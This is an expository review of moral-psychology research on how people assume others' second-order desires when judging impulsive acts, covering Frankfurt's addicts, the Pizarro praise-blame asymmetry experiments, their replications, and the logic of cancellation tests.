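# How people attribute motives by default: cancellation tests and the assumption of goodness

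## What it is to assume a motive

People who judge what someone did usually also form a view of what that person wanted, even when nobody has told them. Psychologists and philosophers have paid particular attention to assumptions about whether a person welcomes or rejects the impulse they acted on. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, studied these assumptions with short stories that they gave to students at Yale University. In one, uncontrollable anger overwhelms a man named Jack, and he smashes the window of a car parked too close to his own. In another, uncontrollable sympathy overwhelms him, and he gives his only jacket to a homeless man even though it is freezing outside.

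Neither story describes how Jack feels about having such impulses. He may be proud of his temper, and he may consider his sympathy a weakness. Readers blamed characters like Jack less for doing wrong on an overwhelming impulse than for doing wrong calmly, but they praised impulsive good deeds about as much as deliberate ones. Pizarro and colleagues proposed that readers made a favourable assumption in both cases, that Jack would rather not have his anger and that he is content to have his sympathy.

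### Desires about desires

The terms for describing what readers add come from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. A second-order desire, which psychologists also call a metadesire, is a desire about one's own desires, such as wishing not to crave a drug.

In his best-known illustration, Frankfurt compares drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, always in vain. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt holds that he makes that desire more truly his own by siding with it, and withdraws from the other, so it makes sense for him to say that the force driving him to the drug is not his. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls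 a wanton, may feel the same conflicting desires and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he does not care which desire wins. A third addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to revive his craving if it began to fade.

Frankfurt used the willing addict to argue that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have wanted or done something else. The addict's will is not free, since the craving would drive him to the drug whatever he wished. He still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", and he may be morally responsible for taking it, because he wants to be moved by the craving that moves him. Frankfurt also had a separate argument for this view, based, as the philosopher Greenspan explains, on people who act for reasons of their own while some cause unknown to them would have produced the same act anyway.

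A wish about a desire matters so much to blame partly because blame falls on a person and not just on an event. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, describe a family of theories on which an act deserves praise or blame only if it expresses something about who the agent really is, as opposed to stray thoughts and compulsive urges. Philosophers call this part of a person the deep self, and psychologists call it the true self. Second-order desires are one candidate for what it consists of. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, starts instead from the difference between wanting something and judging it to be good. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, had already tied the strength of indignation to the size of the injury and to how far the offender willed it or was indifferent to it.

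The philosopher Scanlon makes a distinction that complicates using the unwilling addict to support any of this. He separates the question of what makes a desire truly ours from the question of what makes us responsible for acting on it. He notes that the two coincide in this addict, who is estranged from his craving and also not responsible for taking the drug. Because they coincide, the example cannot show that one depends on the other.

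Frankfurt's concept of second-order desires does not require them to be good. He states in a footnote that people may form them capriciously and on any basis. For example, a man can wish he were more ruthless. The claim that people ordinarily expect second-order desires to be good is about the people judging, so it needed separate evidence.

### What makes an attribution a default

A default attribution is an assumption about someone's mental state that people make when nothing has been said about it, and give up when told otherwise. Default assumptions are also common outside morality. Someone who hears that a friend has bought a dog will assume that it has four legs. If they then learn that it lost one in an accident, they will drop the assumption without feeling that the friend misled them.

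A default assumption differs from both an inference and a fixed conviction. If Jack ran after the driver to apologise, a reader would infer from this clue that he regretted his anger, whereas a default needs no clue. A reader who still believed Jack regretted his anger after learning that he was proud of his temper would be showing a fixed conviction. Readers give up a default when the story contradicts it, and researchers rely on this when they test for one by stating the opposite.

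According to Pizarro and colleagues, people assume "all things being equal" that an agent has good second-order desires, and they give up this assumption when the agent deliberately does something bad. So learning that the agent smashed the window calmly and intentionally is enough to cancel the assumption, even without an explicit report about the agent's wishes.

They claim only that readers assume Jack would take a stand on his angry impulse if he had the chance to deliberate, or that he took one at some time in the past. Readers need not picture him weighing his anger while his fist is in the air. This makes the proposal more psychologically plausible but also harder to check, since a reader can hold such an assumption without ever having put it into words.

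### Doing good, wanting good, and wanting to want it

"People assume the best of others" can mean at least three things: that people assume others do good things, that they want good things, or that they want to want good things. These assumptions are easy to confuse, but they are independent, as variations on the example of Jack and the homeless man will show.

A person can do something good, want something good, or want to want it, each without the other two. Jack might hand over the jacket only because he lost a bet, without wanting the man to be warm or wanting to be someone who would care. He might feel a strong pull to help, but consider such feelings soft, wish he were rid of them, and walk on. Or he might feel nothing for the man, be ashamed of that, wish he were more compassionate, and still walk on.

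Frankfurt argued that a person can want to want something without already wanting it even a little, as in the last case. His example is a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better. The physician has no desire at all to take the drug, and might even arrange things so that he could not get it. Frankfurt distinguished this from a stronger attitude, a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Someone with a second-order volition must already have the desire in question. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition, while the unfeeling Jack only wants to have the desire.

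The window story is compatible with only one of the three favourable assumptions about Jack, the one about what he wants to want. It contradicts the assumption that he does good things, because he did a bad one, and the assumption that he wants good things, because he was full of rage and acted on it. In the jacket story, the deed and the impulse are both good, and again only his attitude to the impulse is left unstated.

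### How the experiments work

Frankfurt kept the addiction the same and changed only the addict's attitude to it. Psychologists do something similar with many readers in vignette experiments. They write versions of a one- or two-sentence story that differ in one respect, randomly assign who reads which version or in what order, and collect ratings on a numbered scale. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers attribute the difference to the words they changed.

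Pizarro and colleagues used nine-point scales, such as one from extreme blame to extreme praise with a neutral midpoint, and scored each answer by its distance from the midpoint. The strongest blame for a bad act and the strongest praise for a good one both scored 4, so the researchers could compare how much blame and praise fell when the act was impulsive.

Schwartz and Inbar (2023) used a simpler design in the more recent *Is it good to feel bad about littering?* They wrote three versions of stories about sixteen minor misdeeds, such as speeding, gossiping and littering. Readers learned either only that Kyle occasionally litters, or also that he believes littering is wrong, or also that he does not. In the second study, 391 people in the United States each read six stories, two of each version, and rated the character of the person in each. Compared with the version that left out his beliefs,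 they rated Kyle's character 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale when he thought littering was wrong, and 0.22 points lower when he did not.

Each reader in that study saw all three versions, so the changed detail may have stood out more than it would in ordinary life. Schwartz and Inbar therefore ran a third study in which 1,092 people read one story each, and the character ratings showed the same pattern.

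The method itself also has weaknesses. Schwartz and Inbar chose everyday misdeeds partly because much earlier work had used missile strikes and lifeboats, and some critics doubt that people judge such cases the way they judge their neighbours. Jack's stories are less exotic, but the reader still has no stake in the outcome. Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that mere observers find it easy to be lenient, and that a reader might react very differently if the car were their own. It is also difficult to change only one thing between stories. The calm Jack and the furious Jack differ in emotion as well as self-control.

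### What mediation analysis can and cannot do

If people respond differently to two versions of a story, the changed words matter, but the difference alone does not show how those words affected the responses. Mediation analysis is the usual statistical check of whether one variable affects another through a third, called the mediator.

Schwartz and Inbar suspected that Kyle's beliefs about littering affect opinions of his character because readers infer from them what Kyle really wants. They asked readers how far they agreed that Kyle wishes he didn't litter, that he really wants to litter, and that he feels good about littering. These questions concern the act more than the desire behind it, so they capture second-order desires only loosely, but Schwartz and Inbar thought this wording would be clearer. They then tested whether the version of the story changed both the character ratings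 and the ratings of what Kyle wants, and how much it still affected the character ratings once they held the ratings of his wishes constant. The character ratings differed by a little under 0.6 of a point between the version in which Kyle thinks littering is wrong and the version in which he does not. The perceived wishes accounted for about 0.51 of that difference, and the remaining 0.06 was too small to distinguish from zero.

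This result is less conclusive than it sounds, although researchers often write that the mediator explains the effect in such cases. The researchers randomly assigned each reader a story but only measured what the reader believed about Kyle's wishes, so the link between that belief, which is the mediator, and the character ratings is a correlation. Readers who had already warmed to Kyle might have credited him with better wishes for that reason, or generous readers might have given high marks on both. Pizarro and colleagues, who used the same kind of analysis, found that varying the order of their questions made no difference, which is reassuring about the questionnaire but leaves these other possibilities open.

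The measured belief may also merely accompany the belief that produces the effect, and in Jack's case there is a concrete reason to worry about this. Pizarro and colleagues found that perceived second-order desires accounted statistically for the different treatment of blame and praise. Faraci and Shoemaker quote a later finding by Newman, De Freitas and Knobe that beliefs about the true self explain the same effect. If readers who think Jack rejects his anger also tend to think the anger is not really him, then each measure will pass the test as long as the other is left out, and repeating the test with more readers will not show which belief is responsible.

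Researchers have proposed three explanations for the favourable judgements. Pizarro and colleagues hold that readers assume the agent has good second-order desires, and that they judge an impulsive act by whether the agent would welcome or reject the impulse. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, defends the good-true-self view, on which readers see whatever draws a person towards the good as who that person really is, whether or not the person approves of it. Faraci and Shoemaker propose the benefit-of-the-doubt view, on which readers separate a bad act from the agent's true self only when a cause outside the agent's agency is readily available.

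## The view that people assume good second-order desires

According to nearly every theory of moral blame since Aristotle, people must have control over an act to be responsible for it. In *You're Worse When You're Hiding The Cocaine*, a Religion Dispatches interview about his research, Pizarro gives the example of someone who kills a spouse they have just caught cheating. People used to blame such a killer less, because rage had taken away some of the killer's control.

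People can also lose control and do something good. Pizarro imagines someone so overcome with sympathy for a homeless person that he empties his wallet. He had no more control than the enraged spouse, so if praise depends on control, he should get less of it than someone who thought it over first. Yet in experiments by Pizarro and colleagues, impulsiveness lowered blame but not praise, a pattern known as the praise-blame asymmetry.

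Pizarro and colleagues set out to show that people could be judging good and bad impulsive acts by the same standard, although the difference in their judgments looks at first like favouritism. Kant held that an act outside the agent's control does not qualify for true moral evaluation, however good it is, and by that standard people are too generous to impulsive helpers.

### One rule for blame and praise

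A calm decision is evidence of what a person approves of. If Jack smashes the car window deliberately, he had a chance to reconsider and went ahead, so a reader can conclude that he approved of doing it. The reader can't conclude this if Jack acted on an overwhelming impulse.

According to Pizarro and colleagues, the reader then assumes by default that Jack has good second-order desires, and judges him by the desire he identifies with most.

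A reader who makes this assumption blames Jack less in the story where rage overcomes him, because the reader thinks he didn't want to act on it. In the story where sympathy overcomes him, the reader thinks he was happy to act on it and so has no reason to praise him less.

Readers who reason like this discount any impulsive act, good or bad, if they think the agent rejects the impulse. They happen to think so only when the impulse is bad. A plain preference for good acts would produce the same ratings, but the two explanations make different predictions about a story that contradicts the assumption. If readers are discounting rejected impulses, they should praise Jack less when they learn that he wishes he were less sympathetic, even though his jacket helps the homeless man just as much.

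Pizarro and colleagues think people learn to reason about second-order desires from ordinary life. Dieters may avoid driving past fast-food restaurants, for example, because they expect to give in if they see one. People use such experiences to understand other people's impulsive acts. The explanation covers only acts caused by the agent's own desire. It doesn't apply if someone shoves Jack into the car window, because Jack then has no impulse to welcome or reject.

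### Experiment 1: blame falls and praise does not

The first experiment tested whether the asymmetry exists. Pizarro and colleagues gave each of 189 Yale undergraduates three short stories of the same kind: deliberate good acts, impulsive good acts, deliberate bad acts or impulsive bad acts. In one good story, a man gives an elderly woman $50 to cover her grocery bill. In one bad story, a man walks out of a restaurant without paying his $50 bill. The deliberate characters acted on well-reasoned beliefs, and the impulsive ones on a compelling urge.

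The students rated how moral or immoral the behaviour was, how much praise or blame the person should receive, and how positively or negatively others should judge him. Their answers to the three questions agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one score out of 4.

Deliberate acts scored 2.2 on average and impulsive acts 1.7, but most of this drop came from the bad acts. Pizarro and colleagues report a t value of 5.43 for the difference between deliberate and impulsive bad acts, and only 1.30 for good acts. A t value is a difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Researchers usually count a value above about 2 as reliable. Together with the averages, these t values imply that blame fell by roughly 0.8 of a point and praise by roughly 0.2. A direct test confirmed that impulsiveness affected blame more than praise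 (p < .05).

The students reacted more strongly to the bad acts (an average of 2.5) than to the good ones (1.5), so praise had less room to fall. To address this, Pizarro and colleagues made the good acts more impressive in the next experiment.

### Experiment 2: the reluctant helper

The second experiment tested the prediction about a helper who rejects his own sympathy. It included the stories about Jack's jacket and the car window. Forty-seven paid Yale students each read twelve new stories, six about good acts and six about bad ones. In each set of six, the character acted deliberately in two stories, on an uncontrollable impulse in two, and on an uncontrollable impulse that he would rather not have had in the other two.

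Impulsiveness again lowered blame (t = 4.23) but did not reliably lower praise (t = 1.67). This time the good and bad acts drew about equally strong reactions in the deliberate and impulsive stories, so a lack of room for praise to fall could not explain why it did not reliably do so.

Praise and blame ratings were sharply lower than in the other stories when the story added that the character would rather not have had the impulse (F = 66.04, p < .001). The reluctant helper received less praise, as the researchers had predicted. The reluctant wrongdoer also received less blame, but praise dropped more. Blame and praise were about equal in the other stories, but blame was clearly stronger in these.

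The larger drop in praise makes sense if readers had assumed good second-order desires. They would already have supposed that Jack dislikes his temper, so being told this would teach them little, but they would have to change their minds on learning that he is not content with his sympathy. The drop also counts against the idea that people are simply generous with praise for good deeds, since the helper did just as much good as before.

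The further drop in blame is harder to interpret. Pizarro and colleagues say the extra information confirmed what readers had assumed, and people may well give more weight to a stated fact than to their own guess. But blame would also fall if readers had assumed nothing about whether the wrongdoer welcomed his impulse and the information was new to them. The experiment had no story in which a character welcomed his bad impulse, so it could not show whether learning this raises blame.

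Pizarro and colleagues raise another problem themselves. Readers who learned that Jack would rather not have had his impulse may have thought he regretted what he did. Regret comes later, whereas a second-order desire exists at the same time as the impulse it is about. Earlier research had found that people blame wrongdoers less if they apologise or express regret. For the good acts, this reading would mean that the reluctant helper wanted his jacket back, and people may think less of a gift if the giver regrets it, whatever he thought of his sympathy at the time.

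### Experiment 3: what readers thought the agent wanted

The third experiment avoided this problem by asking readers about the character's wishes instead of stating them in the stories. Thirty-seven paid Yale students each read eight new stories about deliberate and impulsive acts. They made the same moral judgements as before, and impulsiveness again lowered blame (t = 3.03) but not praise (t = 1.16).

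The students also answered three questions on nine-point scales about what the character wanted. One asked how much he would rather not have the impulse, another how much he wanted to have it, and the third how much he really wanted to do what he did. A score of 1 meant he really did not want such an impulse, 9 meant he really did, and 5 meant neither. The average was 6.8 for characters who did good things and 4.8 for characters who did bad things impulsively.

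Pizarro and colleagues then used mediation analysis to test whether these beliefs could account for the asymmetry. Impulsiveness affected judgements of good and bad acts differently (F = 11.98, p = .001), but once they held the beliefs constant, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance (F = 1.05, p = .31). As with Kyle's littering, this shows that the beliefs and the moral judgements varied together, but not that the beliefs came first.

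### Whether readers assume that bad impulses are unwelcome

Pizarro and colleagues take the average of 4.8 to show that readers believe the wrongdoer's second-order desires conflict with his impulse, which is a generous reading of a score so close to 5, the midpoint labeled "neither". The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6, which for 37 students gives a standard error of about 0.26, so the average is not significantly different from 5. The 6.8 for good acts is about seven standard errors above the midpoint. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that readers think people approve of their good impulses, but little evidence that readers think people reject their bad ones.

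Perhaps readers assume that a helper approves of his impulse but make no such assumption about a wrongdoer, either way. They would then see the furious Jack more as Frankfurt's wanton, who has no preference about which desire he acts on, than as his unwilling addict, who hates his craving. Alternatively, some readers may assume that Jack hates his temper while others assume that he is proud of it, and their answers cancel out. The average does not show which explanation is correct.

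The asymmetry could survive this revision. If readers give full blame or praise only when they believe the agent approves of the impulse, they will still reduce blame for the window-smashing but not praise for the gift, because they believe only the gift-giver approves of the impulse. But people would then be assuming good second-order desires only in those who had just done something good, rather than in people generally, which is a much less charitable default.

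The wording of the questions could have hidden a stronger belief that Jack hates his temper. The third question, "To what extent did this person really want to do what he did?", is about the act. A literal-minded reader would answer with Jack's first-order desire, and in one obvious sense an enraged man does want to smash the window. Someone who was sure that Jack hates his temper could therefore have given a high answer and pulled the average up towards 5. Other readers may have taken "really" as a question about who Jack is deep down, which is closer to the true self than to second-order desires.

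Answers to the three questions tended to correlate, which is some evidence that the questions measured the same thing. But the answers could also correlate because readers based all three on a general impression of whether Jack is a decent man.

A later experiment suggests that the wording did not cause the middling score. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) asked only the clearest of the three questions, how far the character wanted to have the impulse. The average for impulsive bad acts was 4.81 on the nine-point scale, almost the same as in the original study. For impulsive good acts it was 5.53, much closer to the midpoint than the original 6.8. The two figures for good acts may not be strictly comparable, because the original one appears to include deliberate acts, for which people assume more approval. Even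 so, the assumption that people welcome their good impulses looks weaker here than Pizarro and colleagues found.

### How well the asymmetry replicates

The original evidence came from 273 students at one university, and two of the three experiments had fewer than fifty participants each. In those two, every student read every kind of story, which yields more data from a small sample but may make students notice the details that vary. The choice of stories also matters, since in Experiment 3 the two stories of each kind unexpectedly drew different patterns of judgement. The asymmetry appeared in the average of both.

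Newman and colleagues repeated the test with a larger and more varied group, in a study that also measured beliefs about the true self. They obtained stories from Pizarro and colleagues and recruited 327 adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read only one story, so nobody could compare versions. The stories included Jack and his jacket, Jack and the car window, and a new one about a male mathematics teacher who either encourages his female students or fails to call on them.

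Blame fell from 7.93 for deliberate acts to 7.24 for impulsive ones, on a scale where 5 is neutral and 9 is extreme. Praise fell from 6.96 to 6.66, which was not a reliable difference. Newman and colleagues describe this as a replication, and the pattern matches the original one. But the claimed asymmetry is that blame falls more than praise, and the direct test of that difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .08). The effect was also stronger in some stories than in others.

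| Experiment | Participants | Effect of impulsiveness on blame (t) | Effect on praise (t) | Direct test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizarro and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 189 | 5.43 | 1.30 | p < .05 |
| Pizarro and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 47 | 4.23 | 1.67 | only reported together with the reluctant characters |
| Pizarro and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 37 | 3.03 | 1.16 | p < .01 |
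| Newman and colleagues | 327 | 3.81 | about 1.0 | p = .08 |

The drop in blame is well supported, since it appeared clearly in all four experiments. The claim that praise does not fall is less certain, because the experiments could have missed a drop. People disagreed more about how much praise good acts deserve than about how much blame bad acts deserve, which makes a drop in praise harder to detect. In the 2014 data, the margin of error around the 0.30 drop in praise is roughly 0.6 in either direction, so praise could have fallen as much as blame did. The four experiments support a weaker claim, that impulsiveness probably lowers praise less than it lowers blame. A small drop in praise is consistent with the explanation based on second-order desires, since some readers may suspect that a man who gives away his only jacket in freezing weather would rather be less impulsive.

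Impulsiveness in these stories means being overwhelmed, which affects people's judgments differently from acting quickly. Newman and colleagues discuss research in which people judged someone who quickly decided to do harm more harshly than someone who deliberated for longer. That fits the idea that people care whether the agent endorses what he does, since rage can suggest that Jack acted against his own wishes, while a quick decision suggests that he had no reservations.

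There seem to be few other direct tests. *A Theory of Moral Praise* (Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro, 2020), a review of the field, cites only these two papers for the finding about impulsive acts. It does cite plenty of evidence that blame and praise differ in other ways, and 20 of the 22 papers that compared them reported some kind of asymmetry. *Asymmetric morality* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2019), for instance, found that blame is more extreme and more finely differentiated than praise. These results make the original finding more plausible, but they also raise the possibility that it is one case of a broader difference that has little to do with second-order desires.

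### Other reasons why praise might not fall

Pizarro and colleagues considered two such possibilities in their original paper. People may praise good deeds mainly to encourage more of them, in which case it makes little difference whether the helper was in control. Or people may think less carefully about good deeds, and so never consider reducing their praise. The researchers argued that neither explanation fits Experiment 2, where readers did reduce their praise for the reluctant helper. To do that, the readers must have paid attention to his state of mind and been willing to withhold praise for a useful act.

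Anderson and colleagues later developed a more sophisticated version of these ideas, based on what blame and praise are for. Blaming someone unfairly can end a friendship or provoke retaliation, whereas too much praise does little harm. People therefore have good reason to check a wrongdoer's intentions and self-control before blaming him, and less reason to check a helper's. Praise serves mainly to build relationships, so people judge a helper by whether he would make a good friend or partner.

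More recent studies give this account mixed support. *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) compared the effects of intentions and outcomes in two online experiments with 623 and 628 participants. Intentions predicted blame much more strongly than outcomes did, with standardised weights of 0.70 and 0.26, while praise depended more on outcomes. This is consistent with people examining a helper's state of mind less closely, but the stories were about whether people meant to help or harm, not whether they could control themselves.

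Tan, Anderson and Basu found in four experiments with 1,617 participants that the size of an act affected judgements of responsibility more when the act was good than when it was bad. This goes against the account of Anderson and colleagues, who had argued that size matters more for blame. The result also makes it hard to argue that people are careless when judging good deeds in general.

The account based on relationships can also explain the reluctant helper. Anderson and colleagues stress that people care a great deal about why someone helps, and do not praise even exceptional generosity if they attribute it to self-interest. A man who wishes he felt less sympathy would probably make a poor friend, so readers who learn of this wish should praise him less. On this explanation, readers need not have assumed anything about his second-order desires beforehand, and may never have thought about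 them before reading the story.

Anderson and colleagues do not present the two explanations as rivals. They still attribute the finding about impulsive acts to an assumption about what the agent would "truly" want, and they treat the less serious consequences of mistaken praise as a reason people look less closely at good acts in general. Experiment 3 gives the more direct evidence that the assumption exists, because its readers reported what they thought the character wanted even though the story gave no hint. But they may have formed an opinion only because they were asked for one.

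## What a cancellation test can show

The story about the helper who would rather not feel so much sympathy is a cancellation test. In such a test, researchers state the opposite of an attribution they suspect readers make by default, then check whether the judgement thought to depend on it changes. When readers praise this helper less, this is some evidence that they would otherwise assume he was content with his sympathy. The strength of this evidence depends on which other versions of the story the researchers compare it with, and on what else readers infer from the added sentence.

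### Two meanings of "cancel"

The word "cancellation" comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who used it for a different test. He wanted to separate what a sentence means from what a speaker merely implies by using it. "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all of them do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a speaker can cancel this implication by adding "Indeed, all do". The addition doesn't contradict the first sentence, so "not all" was never part of its meaning. But nobody can sensibly say that the jester stole the candy and then add that there is no jester.

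Anyone who knows the language well enough to recognise a contradiction can apply Grice's test without an experiment. In Jack's story, a writer can add that Jack wishes he were less sympathetic without contradicting anything, so the original story does not state that he welcomes his sympathy. But this doesn't show that any reader assumed he did. A writer could also add that Jack is left-handed, or that he isn't, without contradiction, although few readers will have assumed either. Researchers have to measure readers' judgements to find out what they assumed.

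Both tests apply to an assumption unrelated to morality. Someone who hears that Jiro wants to be a pilot will probably conclude that he is not a pilot yet. In *Reasoning about want*, Harner and Khemlani (2022) point out that a speaker can cancel this conclusion by explaining that Jiro is a pilot but has forgotten it because of amnesia. They argue that the conclusion comes from the word "want" itself, because people assume by default that someone who wants something does not already have it.

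To check whether people reason this way, Harner and Khemlani, in *A theory of bouletic reasoning*, told 49 people that David is wearing a hat and wants to wear a yellow hat. ("Bouletic" means concerning desires.) They then asked whether David's hat was more likely to be yellow or blue, or whether both were equally likely. In problems of this kind, 51% of answers followed the predicted pattern, which here means choosing blue. Another 22% went the other way, perhaps because people often wear what they want to wear, and 27% were "equally likely". When David's wish was about something else, such as a green scarf, 87% of answers were "equally likely". The word "want" clearly affected what people concluded, so the default can be real even though only about half the answers showed it.

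### Comparing three versions of a story

A complete experimental test needs three versions of the story. The silent version leaves out how the character feels about his impulse, the embracing version adds that he is glad to have it, and the rejecting version adds that he would rather not have it.

If readers of the silent jacket story fully assume that Jack embraces his sympathy, telling them so should make no difference. Praise should be equal in the silent and embracing versions and lower in the rejecting version. A researcher with only the silent and rejecting versions cannot infer this assumption from a drop in praise, because readers who had assumed nothing might also praise Jack less on learning that he rejects his sympathy.

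In the car window case, the favourable assumption is that Jack rejects his anger. If people make this assumption by default, they should blame him equally in the silent and rejecting versions and more in the embracing version.

Blame in the silent version may also fall somewhere between the other two. Imagine that readers give Jack 2.0 points of blame in the silent version, 1.4 in the rejecting version and 2.6 in the embracing version. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that each reader of the silent version either takes Jack to embrace his anger or takes him to reject it, and blames him exactly as much as if the story had said so. If p is the share of readers who take him to embrace it, then:

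silent = p × embraces + (1 − p) × rejects

Rearranging gives:

p = (silent − rejects) / (embraces − rejects) = (2.0 − 1.4) / (2.6 − 1.4) = 0.5

Here p is the strength of the default assumption that the agent embraces his impulse. If people always assume good second-order desires, p should be 1 for good impulses and 0 for bad ones. A value of 0.5 for the furious Jack would mean that readers assume neither that he embraces his impulse nor that he rejects it.

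The formula depends on the assumption that judgements of the silent story average the two readings. The same 0.5 would result if half the readers were sure Jack hates his temper and half were sure he is proud of it, or if every reader were undecided and settled on a middling amount of blame. It would also result if readers never considered Jack's attitude to his anger and arrived at 2.0 for some other reason.

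The spread of the ratings could help distinguish these possibilities, because ratings vary more when readers split into two opposed groups than when they are all undecided. If the invented ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 in both the embracing and rejecting versions, an equal split among readers of the silent version would raise it to about 1.17 there. Researchers would need a few hundred readers of each version to detect such a small difference. Even p is hard to measure precisely, since with 45 readers of each version, an estimate of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction.

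Schwartz and Inbar's study of Kyle, who occasionally litters, did have all three versions, although it varied his moral beliefs and not his second-order desires. Compared with the silent version, his character ratings were 0.36 points higher when he thought littering was wrong and 0.22 points lower when he did not. The same formula gives 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.36), or about 0.38, as the weight that readers of the silent version gave to the possibility that Kyle thought littering was wrong. That is well short of a full favourable default, but Kyle litters out of habit and not on an overwhelming impulse, so readers had less reason to think he was acting against his own wishes.

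### The version that is missing from the 2003 experiments

In their second experiment, Pizarro and colleagues used silent and rejecting versions of impulsive acts, both good and bad, but no embracing version of either, so p cannot be calculated from their results.

The drop in praise for the reluctant helper suggests that p is above 0 for good impulses, but does not show how close it is to 1. If readers fully assumed by default that wrongdoers reject their impulses, blame for the reluctant wrongdoer should not have changed, yet it fell further. Unless readers took the added sentence as a sign of regret, p is therefore above 0 for bad impulses too, and readers make that assumption only partly at best.

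The statistical test makes it hard to judge how much blame dropped. Pizarro and colleagues compared the rejecting stories with the deliberate and impulsive stories combined, pooling good and bad acts. Readers blamed deliberate wrongdoers more than impulsive ones, so the combined average for bad acts was higher than the average for impulsive bad acts alone. A test of the default should compare the rejecting version only with the silent version of the same impulsive act.

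The missing version of the car-window story would describe a Jack who is overwhelmed by uncontrollable anger and is glad to have such a temper. He would resemble Frankfurt's willing addict, who cannot resist his craving and does not want to. If Pizarro and colleagues are right, readers should blame this Jack more than the Jack in the version that doesn't mention how he feels about his anger, even though he has no more control over his actions. If readers blamed both equally, they would probably be excusing the loss of control regardless of what the person thinks of the impulse.

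The calm Jack cannot substitute for him. The calm Jack presumably approves of smashing the window, but he is also in control of himself, and either his approval or his self-control could explain any extra blame.

### Wanting to do what one is forced to do

Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, came closer to the missing case. They tested Frankfurt's idea that people can be responsible for an act they could not avoid if they identify with it. They took identifying with an act to mean wanting to do it and endorsing doing it.

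In their stories, a man named Bill discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers order Bill to shoot Frank. In one version, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and shoots him without reluctance. In the other, he has decided to forgive his wife and Frank, and he is horrified by the order but obeys it.

The researchers also varied how much choice Bill had. In the mildest version, troops have surrounded the plane, the hijackers are nervous, and Bill thinks he might be able to overpower them. In a harsher one, the hijackers point four machine guns at him and threaten to kill him, Frank and ten other passengers if he refuses. In the most extreme version, they inject him with a "compliance drug", and he watches his own hand fire the pistol.

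Seventy-two students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, read one of the versions without the drug, and 48 others read one from the full set. They rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death.

| | Bill might be able to resist | Bill faces four machine guns | Bill is under the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
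| Bill does not want to kill Frank | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Students held Bill 1.0 to 1.7 points more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, and the overall difference was reliable in both experiments (F = 6.83 and F = 9.89). Wanting a bad outcome raised responsibility even when the agent had almost no choice, which makes it more plausible that readers would blame a Jack who is proud of his temper more than one who hates it. The estimates for the drug story are rough because only about eight students read each version.

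The stories differ from Jack's, though. The force that overcomes Bill comes from other people, whereas Jack's anger is his own, and Pizarro and colleagues' explanation covers only acts caused by the agent's own desire. Bill also both wants to kill Frank and approves of doing so, so his attitude is not purely a second-order desire. No version describes a Bill who wants to kill Frank but hates himself for wanting it. Woolfolk and colleagues say only that identification is related to second-order desires.

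The willing Bill had also decided to commit murder before the hijackers appeared. Students may have blamed him for this decision, since nobody forced him to make it. Woolfolk and colleagues acknowledge that students may have held Bill responsible because he at least controlled what he wished for. They leave open whether a passing wish to harm someone would have the same effect as his settled plan.

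The experiments also cannot show what readers assume about Bill when the story leaves out his wishes, because no one rated Bill's responsibility in a hijacking story of that kind. In a third experiment, 48 Princeton students read about the hijackings without being told whether Bill wanted to kill Frank, but they rated only how free Bill was. They rated his responsibility only in an extra story in which he buys a gun and kills Frank with no hijackers involved, and the average rating was 6.44.

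### What else readers take from the added sentence

A cancellation test works only if readers believe the sentence that the researchers add and change nothing else in their picture of the character.

Students could easily have doubted the compliance drug, and Woolfolk and colleagues asked them to "suspend disbelief" about it. Students still rated the unwilling Bill's responsibility for a shot he could not feel himself fire at 2.25 on a scale that started at 1. The researchers suggest that some people avoid the lowest point on any scale, but some students may also have doubted that a drug could leave Bill with no choice at all.

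Readers could also doubt that a man is proud of losing his temper. Suppose this doubt lowers the invented figure for the embracing version from 2.6 to 2.3. The formula then gives 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67, instead of 0.5. The calculated default changes even though readers of the silent version assume the same thing as before.

Readers may also believe the sentence but infer too much from it. If they conclude that the furious Jack regrets what he did, they will blame him less because of his remorse as well as his second-order desire. Suppose that without the hint of regret, blame in the rejecting version would have been 1.7 instead of 1.4. The formula then gives 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. If regret explained the entire drop in blame, the rejecting version would have scored 2.0 without it, the same as the silent version, and p would be 0. The further drop in blame in 2003 is therefore compatible with a full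 favourable default, but only if regret caused all of it.

Some readers invent an explanation when a sentence conflicts with what they expect. Harner and Khemlani found this problem with a default that has no moral content. They asked 49 people whether pairs of statements could both be true, such as "May has written three best-selling books" and "May wants to be an author." People accepted 60% of these pairs, compared with 84% when the wish was unrelated, such as wanting to be a doctor. The researchers had expected more people to see a conflict and suspect that many explained it away, for example by imagining that May had given up writing and wanted to return to it. A reader who learns that Jack wishes he were less sympathetic may likewise imagine that people have exploited his kindness, and judge him by that story.

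The word "want" could cause trouble in an embracing version too. Saying that Jack "wants to be a sympathetic man" would state a second-order desire, but it might also suggest that he isn't sympathetic yet. Saying that he is glad to be sympathetic would be safer. Pizarro and colleagues' rejecting version avoided this problem, because someone who would rather not have had an impulse evidently had it.

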